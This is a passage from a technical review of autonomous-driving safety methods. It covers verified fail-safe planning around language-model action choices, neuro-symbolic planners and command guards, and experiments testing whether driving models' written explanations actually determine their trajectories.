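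In their system, an ordinary planner proposes a comfortable trajectory that avoids only the most likely motions of other road users. The software then finds what they call the time-to-react, the last moment on this trajectory at which the car could still avoid a collision whatever lawful motions the others make. From there, the software plans a fail-safe trajectory in which the car brakes or swerves. The car may drive the first part of the comfortable trajectory only if a fail-safe ending is attached to it.

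The proof of safety is by induction over planning cycles. The car starts at a standstill and stays there until the software verifies a first plan. Once the car is following a verified plan, it switches to a new one whenever the software finds and verifies one. Otherwise it continues with the old plan, including its fail-safe ending. The old plan is still safe because its forecast covered every lawful motion of the other drivers, including whatever they have done since. Either way, the car has a verified plan in the next cycle, so the same argument applies to every cycle that follows.

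For this to work, the fail-safe trajectory must end in an *invariably safe state*, one from which the car can remain safe for ever. The car could be at a standstill in a suitable place, or it could be following another car at the safe distance under a proven cruise controller, which avoids having to stop on a motorway. Pek and Althoff compute an under-approximation of the set of invariably safe states. It may omit some of these states but contains no others, so any error is on the safe side for the ego vehicle.

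Their set includes states from which braking can no longer prevent a collision but swerving can. With their test car's values, a car travelling at 13.9 m/s needs 28.3 m to stop in front of a stationary obstacle if it brakes at 4 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay. Moving 3.5 m sideways at 8 m/s² takes 1.24 seconds including the same delay, and the car covers 17.2 m in that time. If the next lane is free, the fail-safe manoeuvre can therefore start 11 m later.

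The proof does not depend on the language model. If the model returned action pairs at random, the car would be just as safe, though it would probably stop more often. The guarantee depends on the fallback and assumes that the sensors detect the other road users, the computation finishes in time, and the car follows its planned path closely. Engineers can allow for a known tracking error by enlarging the obstacles, but Pek and Althoff did not study this in detail.

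The safety guarantee also assumes that other road users drive lawfully. Koschi and Althoff call this property "legal safety", meaning that the ego vehicle never causes an accident. They consider absolute safety impossible because another driver can always run into the car from behind. The fail-safe planner ignores vehicles behind the car in its own lane because the law requires them to keep their distance. Pek and Althoff criticise responsibility-sensitive safety for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, which they may not do in reality. Their own proof needs a similar assumption, although SPOT can relax it for individual road users who break the rules.

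### Tests on real roads and in recorded traffic

Althoff and Dolan had already tried an earlier version of online verification on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014). Pek, Manzinger and colleagues applied the version with fail-safe trajectories to critical urban situations recorded in real traffic (*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, 2020). Their simulated car executed only safe trajectories, even when the planner above the safety layer had no information about other traffic. Tech Briefs reported that the group had built a virtual test environment from data collected on drives through Munich.

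Pek and Althoff also tested the method in a BMW 7 Series in 127 driving experiments. In one, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. It accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy of a vehicle, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the car just in front of the dummy. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW swerved around a foam pedestrian with a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², the highest in the series. The BMW remained safe in all 127 experiments. The steering, brakes and tyres were real, so these runs are good evidence that a car can follow the planned trajectories, but they are weaker evidence about traffic because the other moving cars existed only in the BMW's software.

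To see how often the safety layer would intervene in real traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded a human driving a 17 km commuter route near Munich four times, then ran the verifier on the recordings as if the driver's inputs were the planner's. In the drive with the most interventions, it verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations. They examined the other 101 (1.64 per cent) by hand.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
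| *Justified interventions* | |
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 |
| Very uncertain sensor data | 18 |
| Pedestrian entering the road | 3 |
| *Unjustified interventions* | |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 |
| Numerical solver failed | 14 |
| Car ahead left the mapped area | 7 |

The largest group is false alarms caused by a missing rule. In one case the ego vehicle was turning right, and the prediction allowed an oncoming car to turn left into its path because the software had no rule for who had priority. Adding that rule to the prediction would make the car less cautious here, but the proof would then depend on other drivers obeying it. The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30 per cent.

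Koschi and Althoff also tested their method for predicting hidden traffic in a BMW 7 Series, including at junctions where the car had to turn left. SanDRA has run only on recorded data and in simulation, and Lin and colleagues list testing on a research vehicle as future work.

### Two braking rules that cannot both hold

A recorded scene from the German town of Göppingen shows SanDRA's steps in order. The ego vehicle was approaching traffic lights at 7.7 m/s, already braking at 2.1 m/s², behind another car. The lane to its right was available. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the command "drive faster". It returned three pairs:

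1. ACCELERATE, RIGHT-LANE
2. KEEP, RIGHT-LANE
3. DECELERATE, FOLLOW-LANE

The horizon was 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. For the first pair, the reachable set was very small by step 23 and empty at step 24, because the predicted position of the car ahead covered all of it. The second pair also led to an empty set. The third pair passed, even when the verifier allowed for every lawful motion of the other vehicles, and a planner found a trajectory inside its reachable set.

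With the three traffic rules added, the third pair failed as well. The ego vehicle was going too fast to keep the safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule prohibited. No motion satisfied both rules, so the reachable set was empty and the car switched to its fail-safe trajectory, which braked to a standstill.

The fail-safe trajectory could brake abruptly because the formula used by Lin and colleagues accepts only one reason for doing so, which is that the car is executing a fail-safe action. Hard braking is therefore always justified during the fallback and never during an action chosen by the language model. This settles the conflict between the rules without ranking them. It also departs from the ordinary meaning of the law, since most people would consider being too close to the car ahead a good reason to brake. A planner with a lexicographic order could put safe distance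 first and brake only as hard as necessary, whereas SanDRA goes straight to its emergency plan. Lin and colleagues mention relaxing the rules or repairing the trajectory as remedies, but tried neither.

SanDRA checks for collisions against the set-based prediction, but it checks traffic rules only against the most likely trajectories. So if the car ahead brakes unexpectedly, the ego vehicle can still avoid hitting it but may break the safe-distance rule.

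### The cost of caution

Lin and colleagues compared their planner with DiLu in closed-loop tests on highway-env, the simulator from the neural highway study. DiLu is a language-model driver that keeps a memory of past situations and reflects on its decisions. Each drive lasted six seconds, in 30 steps of 0.2 seconds. The table shows results for the densest traffic on a four-lane motorway, with three runs from each of ten starting situations. The distances cover only drives without a collision.

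| System | Drives without collision | Steps with all rules kept (of 30) | Fail-safe steps | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | – | 94.8 m |
| SanDRA, most likely trajectories | 73.3% | 10.9 | 6.8% | 93.7 m |
| The same with traffic rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 25.0% | 68.4 m |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction | 100% | 14.1 | 7.4% | 88.6 m |
| The same with traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 26.9% | 70.1 m |

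Set-based prediction on its own removed all collisions and shortened the average distance by only about 7 per cent compared with DiLu. When the traffic rules were also enforced, the car covered 26 per cent less ground than DiLu and spent around 26 per cent of its time in emergency braking across the three traffic settings. Much of this was because the simulator usually placed the ego vehicle too close to the car ahead at the start. The safe-distance formula was then false from the first step and no action could satisfy it, so the car had to brake until the gap was large enough. The share of emergency braking would probably be lower on a longer drive that started at a proper distance.

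These starting positions also matter for the proof, because its induction assumes that the car starts in a safe state, and many of these drives did not. The simulator has no emergency manoeuvre, so Lin and colleagues used a harder version of its "slower" command in place of a computed fail-safe trajectory. It also has only one command for changing to the left, so SanDRA might verify "change left while slowing down", but the simulator would execute the same command as for "change left while accelerating". The 100 per cent is therefore a good experimental result from 30 short drives, but the theorem does not cover those drives.

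Caution has drawbacks that a six-second drive doesn't reveal. *Don't double it* (2026), a study of how to predict hidden road users, warns that worst-case assumptions can cause deadlocks in dense traffic. They can even create danger by making the automated car unpredictable to others. The extreme case is a planner that expects an infinitely long vehicle to emerge at top speed from behind every obstruction. Koschi and Althoff let engineers adjust the trade-off by switching individual assumptions on or off. Each added assumption about other road users lets the car drive more freely, but the guarantee can fail if that assumption is wrong.

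### What the language model adds

Lin and colleagues also tested the model's suggestions on 800 recorded urban scenes. At least one of GPT-4o's three suggested pairs passed the check in 99.8 per cent of cases on average. This was an easy version of the test, because the verifier was given the other vehicles' future paths from the recordings. It also left out the traffic rules, since many human drivers in such recordings break them, and covered only one second of driving (25 steps of 0.04 seconds). A wider breakdown by type of action, pooled over several settings, gives pass rates of 97.1 to 99.0 per cent for three suggestions and 74.3 to 92.0 per cent for the first alone.

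Speed is a bigger problem. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to answer, and the safety check took 0.033 seconds. A car on a motorway at 25 m/s travels 139 m while GPT-4o answers, and by then the horizon the answer was meant for has passed. The closed-loop drives required a new decision every 0.2 seconds, so the simulator must have waited for the model. A real car would have had to use its fail-safe trajectory in the meantime. A small version of Qwen3, run locally on a desktop graphics card, took 0.67 seconds, which is much faster but still more than three decision steps.

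There are twelve action pairs (four speed actions times three lane actions), and Lin and colleagues found that checking all of them was faster than querying the language model. Even if every pair took 0.033 seconds, the total would be about 0.4 seconds. The check can therefore find the safe actions by itself, and the language model can only help to choose among them.

Other methods can make that choice without a language model. In *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets*, Kochdumper and Bak (2023) compute all the corridors that a car could drive through and pick one with a cost function that penalises lane changes and deviations from a desired speed. Their method runs in real time, and they evaluated it on 2,000 traffic scenarios and in the CARLA simulator.

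The recordings don't show that the model chooses especially well without fine-tuning. In the scenes where the human driver stayed in lane, which were nearly all of them, its first suggestion matched the driver's action about 40 per cent of the time. Drivers mostly held their speed and stayed in lane, so a program that always answered "KEEP, FOLLOW-LANE" would have matched more than half of the time, judging by the published shares of each action. A suggestion that differs from the driver's action isn't necessarily worse, since several actions may be equally good. Fine-tuning on recorded motorway traffic improved the match considerably and raised the share of safe first suggestions above 99 per cent for both GPT-4o and Qwen3.

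A language model has a clearer advantage where preferences are hard to write as a cost function. It can accept instructions such as "drive faster" or "do not change lanes too often" and take the weather into account. In the recorded scenes, telling the model to drive cautiously led to more safe suggestions than telling it to drive aggressively. A model that also received camera images, as Lin and colleagues propose, might notice things that the object list omits, such as a police officer waving traffic through. The experiments so far don't test this advantage. They compare SanDRA with another language-model driver, not with a system in which the same verifier checks all twelve pairs and a simple cost function chooses among those that pass.

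## Symbolic rules inside and around learned planners

In SanDRA, the language model only chooses an action, and a conventional planner computes the trajectory. In many current systems, a neural network produces the trajectory. Engineers can *condition* such a network on a symbolic decision by supplying the decision as an extra input, or *enforce* the decision by blocking every output that contradicts it. Conditioning works only to the extent that the network has learned to use the input. Of three systems published in 2026, NS-Plan and Commit2Drive condition a trajectory planner on a decision, while the third, a safety guard, enforces limits on the commands of a finished driving network.

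### NS-Plan: a logic solver inside the planner

Wei and AbdAlmageed describe NS-Plan in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*. A perception network turns camera images into logical facts about each object's type, distance, speed and time to collision. The language model Qwen3 reads the facts and writes three to six rules for the current scene. Each rule suggests one of nine actions, such as "yield" or "turn left", and one of six target speeds. Software checks the rules for format errors and contradictions, and sends faulty ones back to the model.

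The logic solver Clingo then combines these rules with fixed safety axioms and selects one action and one speed. Emergency avoidance ranks highest, followed by safety precautions, while legal compliance and efficiency share the lowest rank. A rule for stopping therefore overrides a rule for driving on when the light is green but a pedestrian is in the road.

The decision enters the trajectory planner in two places. A learned vector for the decision influences the shape of the path, and a learned offset changes the starting speed of a vehicle-motion model. The network supplies an acceleration a and a steering angle δ, and the model computes the position (x, y), speed v and heading ψ:

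x′ = v·cos ψ, y′ = v·sin ψ, v′ = a, ψ′ = v·tan δ / L

where L is the distance between the axles. A path that follows these equations never slides sideways. The network then adds a correction:

final path = model path + λ·tanh(correction)

The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the correction moves each point by at most λ along each axis.

This construction makes the motion only roughly possible for a car. If λ were 0.5 m, the correction could shift two points half a second apart by up to a metre sideways relative to each other, even for a car standing still. A training penalty discourages such shifts but doesn't rule them out. The speed offset can also make the motion impossible. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s and the offset is −2 m/s, the model path starts at 8 m/s, but no car can lose 2 m/s instantly.

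The network learns to follow the decision entirely from training, and nothing in the equations makes "zero" speed produce a trajectory that stops. Wei and AbdAlmageed add a training penalty that aligns the network's internal features with the decision. This penalty can only make disagreement rarer, although they write that it keeps the two parts "strictly consistent".

They tested NS-Plan on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, against MomAD, a purely neural planner. The average distance from the recorded path over three seconds fell from 0.60 to 0.49 m, and the collision rate, measured as a share of planned time steps, fell from 0.09 to 0.07 per cent. On a subset of turns, the collision rate fell from 0.32 to 0.07 per cent. They also tested each component separately:

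| Version | Distance from recorded path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (MomAD) | 0.60 m | 0.09% |
| With the motion model only | 0.58 m | 0.11% |
| With the logic decisions only | 0.49 m | 0.11% |
| With both | 0.48 m | 0.08% |

The decisions account for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. Collisions became slightly more frequent with either component alone. With both, the collision rate fell from 0.09 to 0.08 per cent, but this is weak evidence of an improvement because the full system's rate varied by about 0.01 percentage points between training runs. None of these figures measures whether the trajectory followed the solver's decisions.

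Distance from a recorded path is also a poor measure of driving. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), a small network that used data such as the car's past path and speed, but no images, did about as well on nuScenes as planners with cameras. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that the car's own speed and motion largely determined the predicted trajectories. NS-Plan has to estimate its speed, so predicting the path from the car's own motion is a less direct shortcut.

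A closed-loop test, in which the car's actions affect what happens next, is more informative. NS-Plan completed only 21.8 per cent of the 220 simulated routes in the Bench2Drive benchmark, compared with 18.1 per cent for MomAD. The language model takes about a second per scene, so in this test it updated the rules every 1.5 seconds, while Clingo made a new decision ten times a second.

### Commit2Drive: training a planner to keep its word

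*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) proves that a planner can ignore the decision it receives and still do as well in training as one that uses it. Recordings of an expert driver contain one trajectory per scene, so the expert's decision is a function of the scene. For any planner that uses the decision, there is a second planner that ignores the decision it receives, works out the expert's decision from the scene, and does what the first would have done. Both have the same error on every recording. Training on such recordings therefore does not favor planners that use the decision, and does not constrain what a planner does when the decision differs from the expert's.

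Commit2Drive is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and text and produces text and a driving trajectory. It states each decision as a commitment with two parts, a class and a target value. A fixed rule can read the class from any trajectory by looking at the speed at the end of three seconds:

- STOP: the final speed is below 0.5 m/s.
- SLOW: the speed has fallen by more than 1 m/s.
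- ACCEL: the speed has risen by more than 1 m/s.
- KEEP: anything else.

The target value is the stopping distance for STOP and the final speed for the others.

To make the planner depend on the commitment, Zhang and colleagues gave it several correct trajectories for the same scene, so that it could no longer fit them all from the scene alone. Their software keeps the expert's path and changes the timing. For a car travelling at 10 m/s, it can produce versions that brake to a standstill at 4 m/s², slow to 7 m/s, hold 10 m/s or reach 11.5 m/s. It discards versions that hit another recorded road user or break one of three traffic rules. Training also penalizes the planner if its trajectory for SLOW does not translate back to SLOW.

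Commit2Drive can still break its commitment, because nothing checks it while the car is driving. Zhang and colleagues call the consistency "learned and not guaranteed". In simulated drives on ten routes, the planned trajectory contradicted the commitment in 1.8 per cent of 1,769 frames when measured over 2.5 seconds, to allow comparison with other models, and in none over the full three seconds. MindDrive, the model that Commit2Drive builds on, had a contradiction rate of 80.1 per cent on the same routes. When the researchers forced a particular decision, Commit2Drive's trajectory followed it in at least 99 per cent of recorded frames. In a version trained without the extra trajectories, all the forced decisions took effect in only 32 per cent of frames, which fits the proof.

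Turning this conditioning into enforcement would take little computation. The fixed rule could reject any trajectory that does not match the commitment, and the car could then switch to a fail-safe trajectory. Zhang and colleagues point out that the rule can detect violations, but their tests do not use it this way.

Even an enforced commitment would constrain the car only loosely. The rule checks only the final speed, so a car that accelerates from 10 to 14 m/s and then brakes to 8 m/s satisfies SLOW. When the perception network reports a red light for the car's lane, the software removes KEEP and ACCEL from the choices but leaves SLOW, so a car that runs the light while slowing from 10 to 7 m/s still meets its commitment. The classes also don't refer to other vehicles, so "yield" has to be translated into STOP or SLOW, as in SanDRA.

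The commitment also lasts for only one plan, because the car plans again at every step. Its actual motion over the following seconds differed from the stated decision in 52.4 per cent of frames. Some of these differences may be sensible responses to traffic, but a passenger who reads "slow" cannot rely on the car slowing down.

On Bench2Drive, Commit2Drive completed 55.9 per cent of routes. MindDrive's published figure is 55.1 per cent, but it completed 46.6 per cent when Zhang and colleagues ran it on their own computer. They also let two hand-written rules, for red lights and imminent collisions, override the model's decisions. The trajectory carried out the rule's decision in 7,372 of 7,375 steps. The driving score, which measures progress along the route minus penalties for infractions, fell from 53.1 to 51.6 on ten routes. That drop is too small to mean much on so few routes, but the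 result doesn't suggest that following the rules almost perfectly improved the driving.

### A guard on the final command

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) leave the trained driving network unchanged and correct its commands just before they reach the vehicle. A command is a pair x = (u, s), where u runs from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle) and s is the steering, also between −1 and 1. Four rules set upper limits on u for obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians, and a fifth limits steering at high speed. The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance in the style of responsibility-sensitive safety.

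The permitted commands form the set C = {x : Dx ≤ g}, where g lists the current limits and the matrix D records which number each rule limits. If the network proposes x₀ = (u₀, s₀), the guard executes the nearest permitted command:

x* = the x in C with the smallest ½‖x − x₀‖²

Apart from the factor ½, the quantity to minimise is (u − u₀)² + (s − s₀)². Because each rule limits either u or s, C is a rectangle, and the guard can minimise the two terms separately. If U is the strictest limit on u and S is the limit on steering in either direction, the solution is

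u* = min(u₀, U), s* = max(−S, min(s₀, S)).

The optimisation therefore amounts to clipping two numbers. It would do more if a rule linked the two axes, but none of the five rules limits braking and steering in combination. A car can still skid when each is within its own limit, because tyres share their grip between braking and cornering.

For a red light, the guard first computes the highest speed from which the car could stop in the remaining distance, then compares it with the current speed v:

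limit on u = (√(2ad) − v)/k, kept between −1 and 1

Here d is the distance to the stop line minus a buffer, a is an assumed braking rate and k is a scaling constant. The guard softens the limit if the perception network has low confidence in its reading of the light. For example, with full confidence and illustrative values of v = 10 m/s, d = 10 m, a = 4 m/s² and k = 5 m/s, the safe speed is √80, or 8.9 m/s, and the limit is −0.21. If the proposed action is (0.3, 0.05), meaning moderate throttle and slight steering, the guard executes (−0.21, 0.05).

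Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call such corrections "safe by construction" as long as perception is correct. The executed command always respects the limits, but they do not prove that the limits stop the car. A proof would need "v is at most the safe speed" to be an invariant, and the formula does not preserve it. When v equals the safe speed, the limit is 0, which forbids throttle but allows the car to coast. As the car coasts toward the line, the safe speed drops below v. The rule requires braking only then, and gently at first. In the example, if full braking is 8 m/s² and weaker commands brake in proportion, the car reaches the start of the buffer at about 5 m/s and stops about 3 m further on, so it crosses the real line if the buffer is shorter than that. Full braking would have stopped it within 6.3 m.

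The guard was nevertheless useful in tests. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attached it to TransFuser v6, one of the strongest learned drivers in simulation, and tested it on the benchmark from *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), which has 100 pairs of simulated routes. One route in each pair presents a familiar hazard, and the other changes it, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal.

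| Routes and driver | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, without guard | 90.2 | 93.3% |
| Familiar, with guard | 86.7 | 92.3% |
| Unfamiliar, without guard | 79.5 | 70.7% |
| Unfamiliar, with guard | 80.0 | 81.3% |

The success rate rose from 70.7 to 81.3 per cent, a gain of 10.6 percentage points, or the reported 15 per cent in relative terms. The reported reduction in collisions of "up to 53%" applies to collisions with pedestrians, which fell from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent of routes. With 100 routes and three runs of each, that is a fall from about 19 runs to 9. Collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0 to 7.7 per cent and collisions with vehicles from 4.7 to 3.3 per cent.

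With the guard, the car drove too slowly on 92.0 per cent of routes, up from 72.3 per cent, and the timeout rate rose by 5 to 8 points. On Bench2Drive, whose hazards the network already handled well, the guard reduced the success rate from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent. The Fail2Drive results without the guard come from a public leaderboard, so differences in set-up may explain some of the smaller changes.

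### When guard and driver share their eyes

The guard gets its list of objects, its map of the scene and the planned path from the driving network. It can help when the network detects a hazard but drives badly anyway. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that TransFuser++, an earlier model in the same series, once detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive on at full speed. In another case, the model failed to detect an obstacle that was clearly visible in its laser data, and a guard that relied on the model's detections would have missed it too.

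Suppose a driver misses one red light in 100, and so does a monitor with its own camera and network. If their errors are independent, both miss the same light once in 10,000. If the monitor uses the driver's perception, it misses every light the driver misses, so both miss one in 100.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues partly avoid this by also using raw radar echoes, which reveal a solid object whether or not the network recognises it. Their guard braked for a wall that the network had mistaken for open road because it was painted with a picture of one. But radar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so the red-light rule still depends on the network's interpretation of the scene.

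The network also influences which obstacles the guard considers, because the guard ignores any that are not close to the planned path. In one test, the network steered into the oncoming lane and the guard stopped the car there. The benchmark records this as a timeout. On a real road, a fail-safe trajectory that ended in the oncoming lane would be unacceptable.

### "Guarantee" and "by construction"

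*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that most public work on end-to-end driving offers empirical safety improvements but no formal guarantees. The three systems fit this description, although each has some property that holds regardless of what the network has learned.

| System | Holds whatever the network outputs | Depends on training or assumptions |
|---|---|---|
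| NS-Plan | The decision follows from the facts and rules given to the solver | Whether the facts and rules are right, and whether the trajectory obeys |
| Commit2Drive | The model never chooses KEEP or ACCEL at a detected red light | Whether it detects the light, and whether the trajectory obeys |
| Safety guard | The command respects the computed limits | Whether perception is right, and whether the limits stop the car |

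Wei and AbdAlmageed describe NS-Plan's decisions as "formally verifiable". This is fair only for the solver's step, where anyone can rerun Clingo on the same input and confirm the result. A language model writes many of the rules, and a rule can be well formed and consistent with the others but still wrong. Of the three papers, *Commit2Drive* uses the word "guarantee" most carefully.

"By construction" can also refer to the training data. Gao and colleagues use the phrase for their records of rule-based planners, in which one run of a program produces both the reasoning and the trajectory, so the two agree in every record. The network trained on these records can still produce reasoning that doesn't match its trajectory.

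### Where the rules run out

The best argument for learned planners is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. *SAH-Drive* (2025) gives the example of an illegally parked car blocking the lane. Its rule-based planner drives cautiously and stays in lane, so the system switches to a learned planner, which looks for a way past, and then switches back. PDM-Closed, a well-known rule-based planner, has difficulty with rare situations, and *RAD-LAD* (2026) attributes this partly to the planner's fixed design. The safety guard also needs a learned driver, because it can brake and limit the steering but cannot find a way around an obstacle.

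Rare situations are hard for learned planners too. *Dash2Sim* (2026) reconstructed work zones from dashcam videos and found that the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, though very conservative, beat every purely learned planner by 20 to 35 points. A learned planner with a rule-based safety mechanism scored highest. On Fail2Drive, the learned planner PlanT 2.0 fell from a perfect score to zero at construction sites when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. The planner had learned to react to cones. Perception was not the problem, because the planner had the exact position of every object.

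A rule-based driver succeeded on 95.3 per cent of the unfamiliar Fail2Drive routes, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it by hand to handle those scenarios. The result therefore shows how well rules work once somebody has written them. Like the planners in the work-zone test, this driver also received exact object positions, whereas a real car has to rely on its sensors. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) addresses this by replacing the learned planners in end-to-end systems with complete textbook planners.

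Researchers have also tried to automate the writing of rules. In *Neuro-Symbolic Program Search for Autonomous Driving Decision Module Design* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues used a computer search to assemble a decision program from twelve slots, each with twelve possible operations, giving about nine trillion combinations. The search also tuned two distance thresholds, for when to slow down and when to catch up with the car ahead. It chose 1.87 and 2.16, compared with the 1.5 and 2.0 that engineers had set by hand. In 50 simulated trials of each task, a program trained on several tasks at once collided in 4 per cent of car-following trials, 12 per cent of merges at a crossroads and 20 per cent of left turns, a task it was not trained on. The program was readable, but Sun and colleagues did not prove any safety properties for it.

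Language models now do some of this work. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used one to write control programs and improve them over many generations. The programs earned a lower average reward than neural networks but did well on safety measures. Such programs may also be easier to verify than a neural network, because a short program with explicit conditions is close to the form that a prover like KeYmaera X accepts.

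## Driving models that state their reasons: does the motion follow the words?

Commit2Drive expresses its decision as one of four classes. Other vision-language-action models write a sentence, for example that the car will slow down because the light ahead is red, and then produce a trajectory. A passenger or an accident investigator would take the sentence as the reason for the motion. If the sentence is the reason, changing it should change the motion. In 2026 several groups tested this, mostly on NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, whose weights anyone can download.

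### How Alpamayo produces a sentence and a trajectory

NVIDIA describes the first of these models in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, then writes a short explanation, which NVIDIA calls a chain of causation. A second network then produces 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second, and simple equations of motion turn them into a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The second network has access to the explanation as well as the images and past motion, so the explanation can influence the path, but nothing forces the network to use it.

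Each training explanation names at most one speed decision, from a list of seven, and at most one lateral decision, from a list of eight. The speed list includes "yield", defined as slowing or stopping to give priority to a specific road user, such as a pedestrian or a car cutting in. Following the car ahead is a separate decision, so in the merging case the ego vehicle would first yield and then follow. The explanation must also give the cause, using only what the cameras had recorded before the decision. In some older datasets, the people or programs writing the explanations had seen the whole clip and cited events that happened after the decision.

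After learning from these examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning, where it generates many outputs and training favours those that score well. The score has separate parts for the quality of the reasoning, the quality of the trajectory, and how well the two agree. NVIDIA reports that this stage improved agreement by 37 per cent.

A model can earn a reward for agreement even if its motion doesn't depend on its words, by working out the right manoeuvre from the images twice, once for the text and once for the trajectory. The proof behind Commit2Drive identifies the same loophole in ordinary training data.

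Later studies disagree about which versions were trained with reinforcement learning, partly because the names changed. The model in the 2025 paper was. NVIDIA renamed the released R1 model in January 2026, according to its project page *Alpamayo 1*. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes that released model as having only supervised training. The model card for the next version, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), lists reinforcement learning, and NVIDIA also used it for the successor, Alpamayo 2 Super. The effect of the reward for agreement can therefore be tested on 1.5 but not on the downloadable R1. The card for 1.5 repeats the 37 per cent figure beside a leftover note to update it, so the figure belongs to the earlier model.

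### Editing the words while the scene stays the same

Manalu and colleagues edited the explanation a model had written, then had the model generate a new trajectory from the edited text and the same images. They measured the average distance between this trajectory and the one generated with the original text. Any change of wording can slightly alter a neural network's output, so they also had a language model paraphrase each explanation and subtracted the shift the paraphrase caused. For comparison, they measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shifts, in metres, for 349 recorded driving events.

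| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation deleted | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Explanation replaced by meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Decision negated with a fixed template | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Decision rewritten as a different one | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

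AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then picks its motion from a fixed set of short movements. Removing the text changes the motion more than reversing its meaning does, so the motion apparently depends on having some text but only slightly on its content. Manalu and colleagues tested ORION on another dataset and found that changing its written decision affected its motion no more than a paraphrase did. That fits ORION's design, because its planner receives an internal summary from the language model, not the written words.

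In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, deleting the explanation has almost no effect on the car's motion, but a wrong explanation changes it. Most likely, the second network can work out the manoeuvre from the images alone, so the model's own explanation adds no information in normal driving, but one that contradicts the images still has some influence.

Manalu and colleagues call this coupling weak because the largest effect is only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh, since a car without cameras has lost nearly everything it needs. The shift at the end of the trajectory, which averaged 2.1 m after 6.4 seconds for the rewritten decisions, is easier to interpret. If the whole shift were along the road, a change in acceleration of 0.1 m/s² would produce it, which is half of what still qualifies as keeping speed in SanDRA. A shift of 2.1 m is very little when "brake"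 replaces "continue", but it would be a lot when "nudge left" replaces "nudge right". The average mixes both kinds of edit, so it doesn't show how often the car's motion followed the rewritten decision.

### Left, right and the bend in the road

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited explanations with the trajectories that followed them. They selected the scenes in which a model's explanation included a planned move to the left or right, and checked which side the trajectory ended on.

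| Model and dataset | Ended on the stated side | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | – |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

On these figures, AutoVLA's trajectory matches its words 93 per cent of the time on DriveLM, while Alpamayo 1.5 does no better than chance. Yet AutoVLA is the model whose trajectory hardly changes when its decision is edited. Both results can be true because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, both the text and the trajectory will show a left turn, even if neither influences the other. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that the words cause the motion.

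Alpamayo's low score may be partly due to how direction was measured. Manalu and colleagues judged it by the sideways position of the last point and do not mention correcting for the shape of the road. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 96 m in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 m, it ends up about 9 m to one side of its original heading, far more than a nudge of less than a metre. NVIDIA also defines a nudge as temporary, so a car that moves left around a parked van may be back in the middle of its lane by the last point. AutoVLA's endpoints are 7 m apart, which suggests that its statements were often about turns, where this measure works well. The 84 apparent contradictions in Alpamayo 1.5 probably include real ones, but the test can't distinguish them from nudges on bends.

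### Erasing objects and hiding inputs

In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues changed the scene instead of the text. They erased the object that a model gave as its reason from every camera image, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new explanations never mentioned the erased object, which is good evidence that the text responds to the images. The motion did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed nearly the same. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspection and give examples, but they do not report how often these cases occur.

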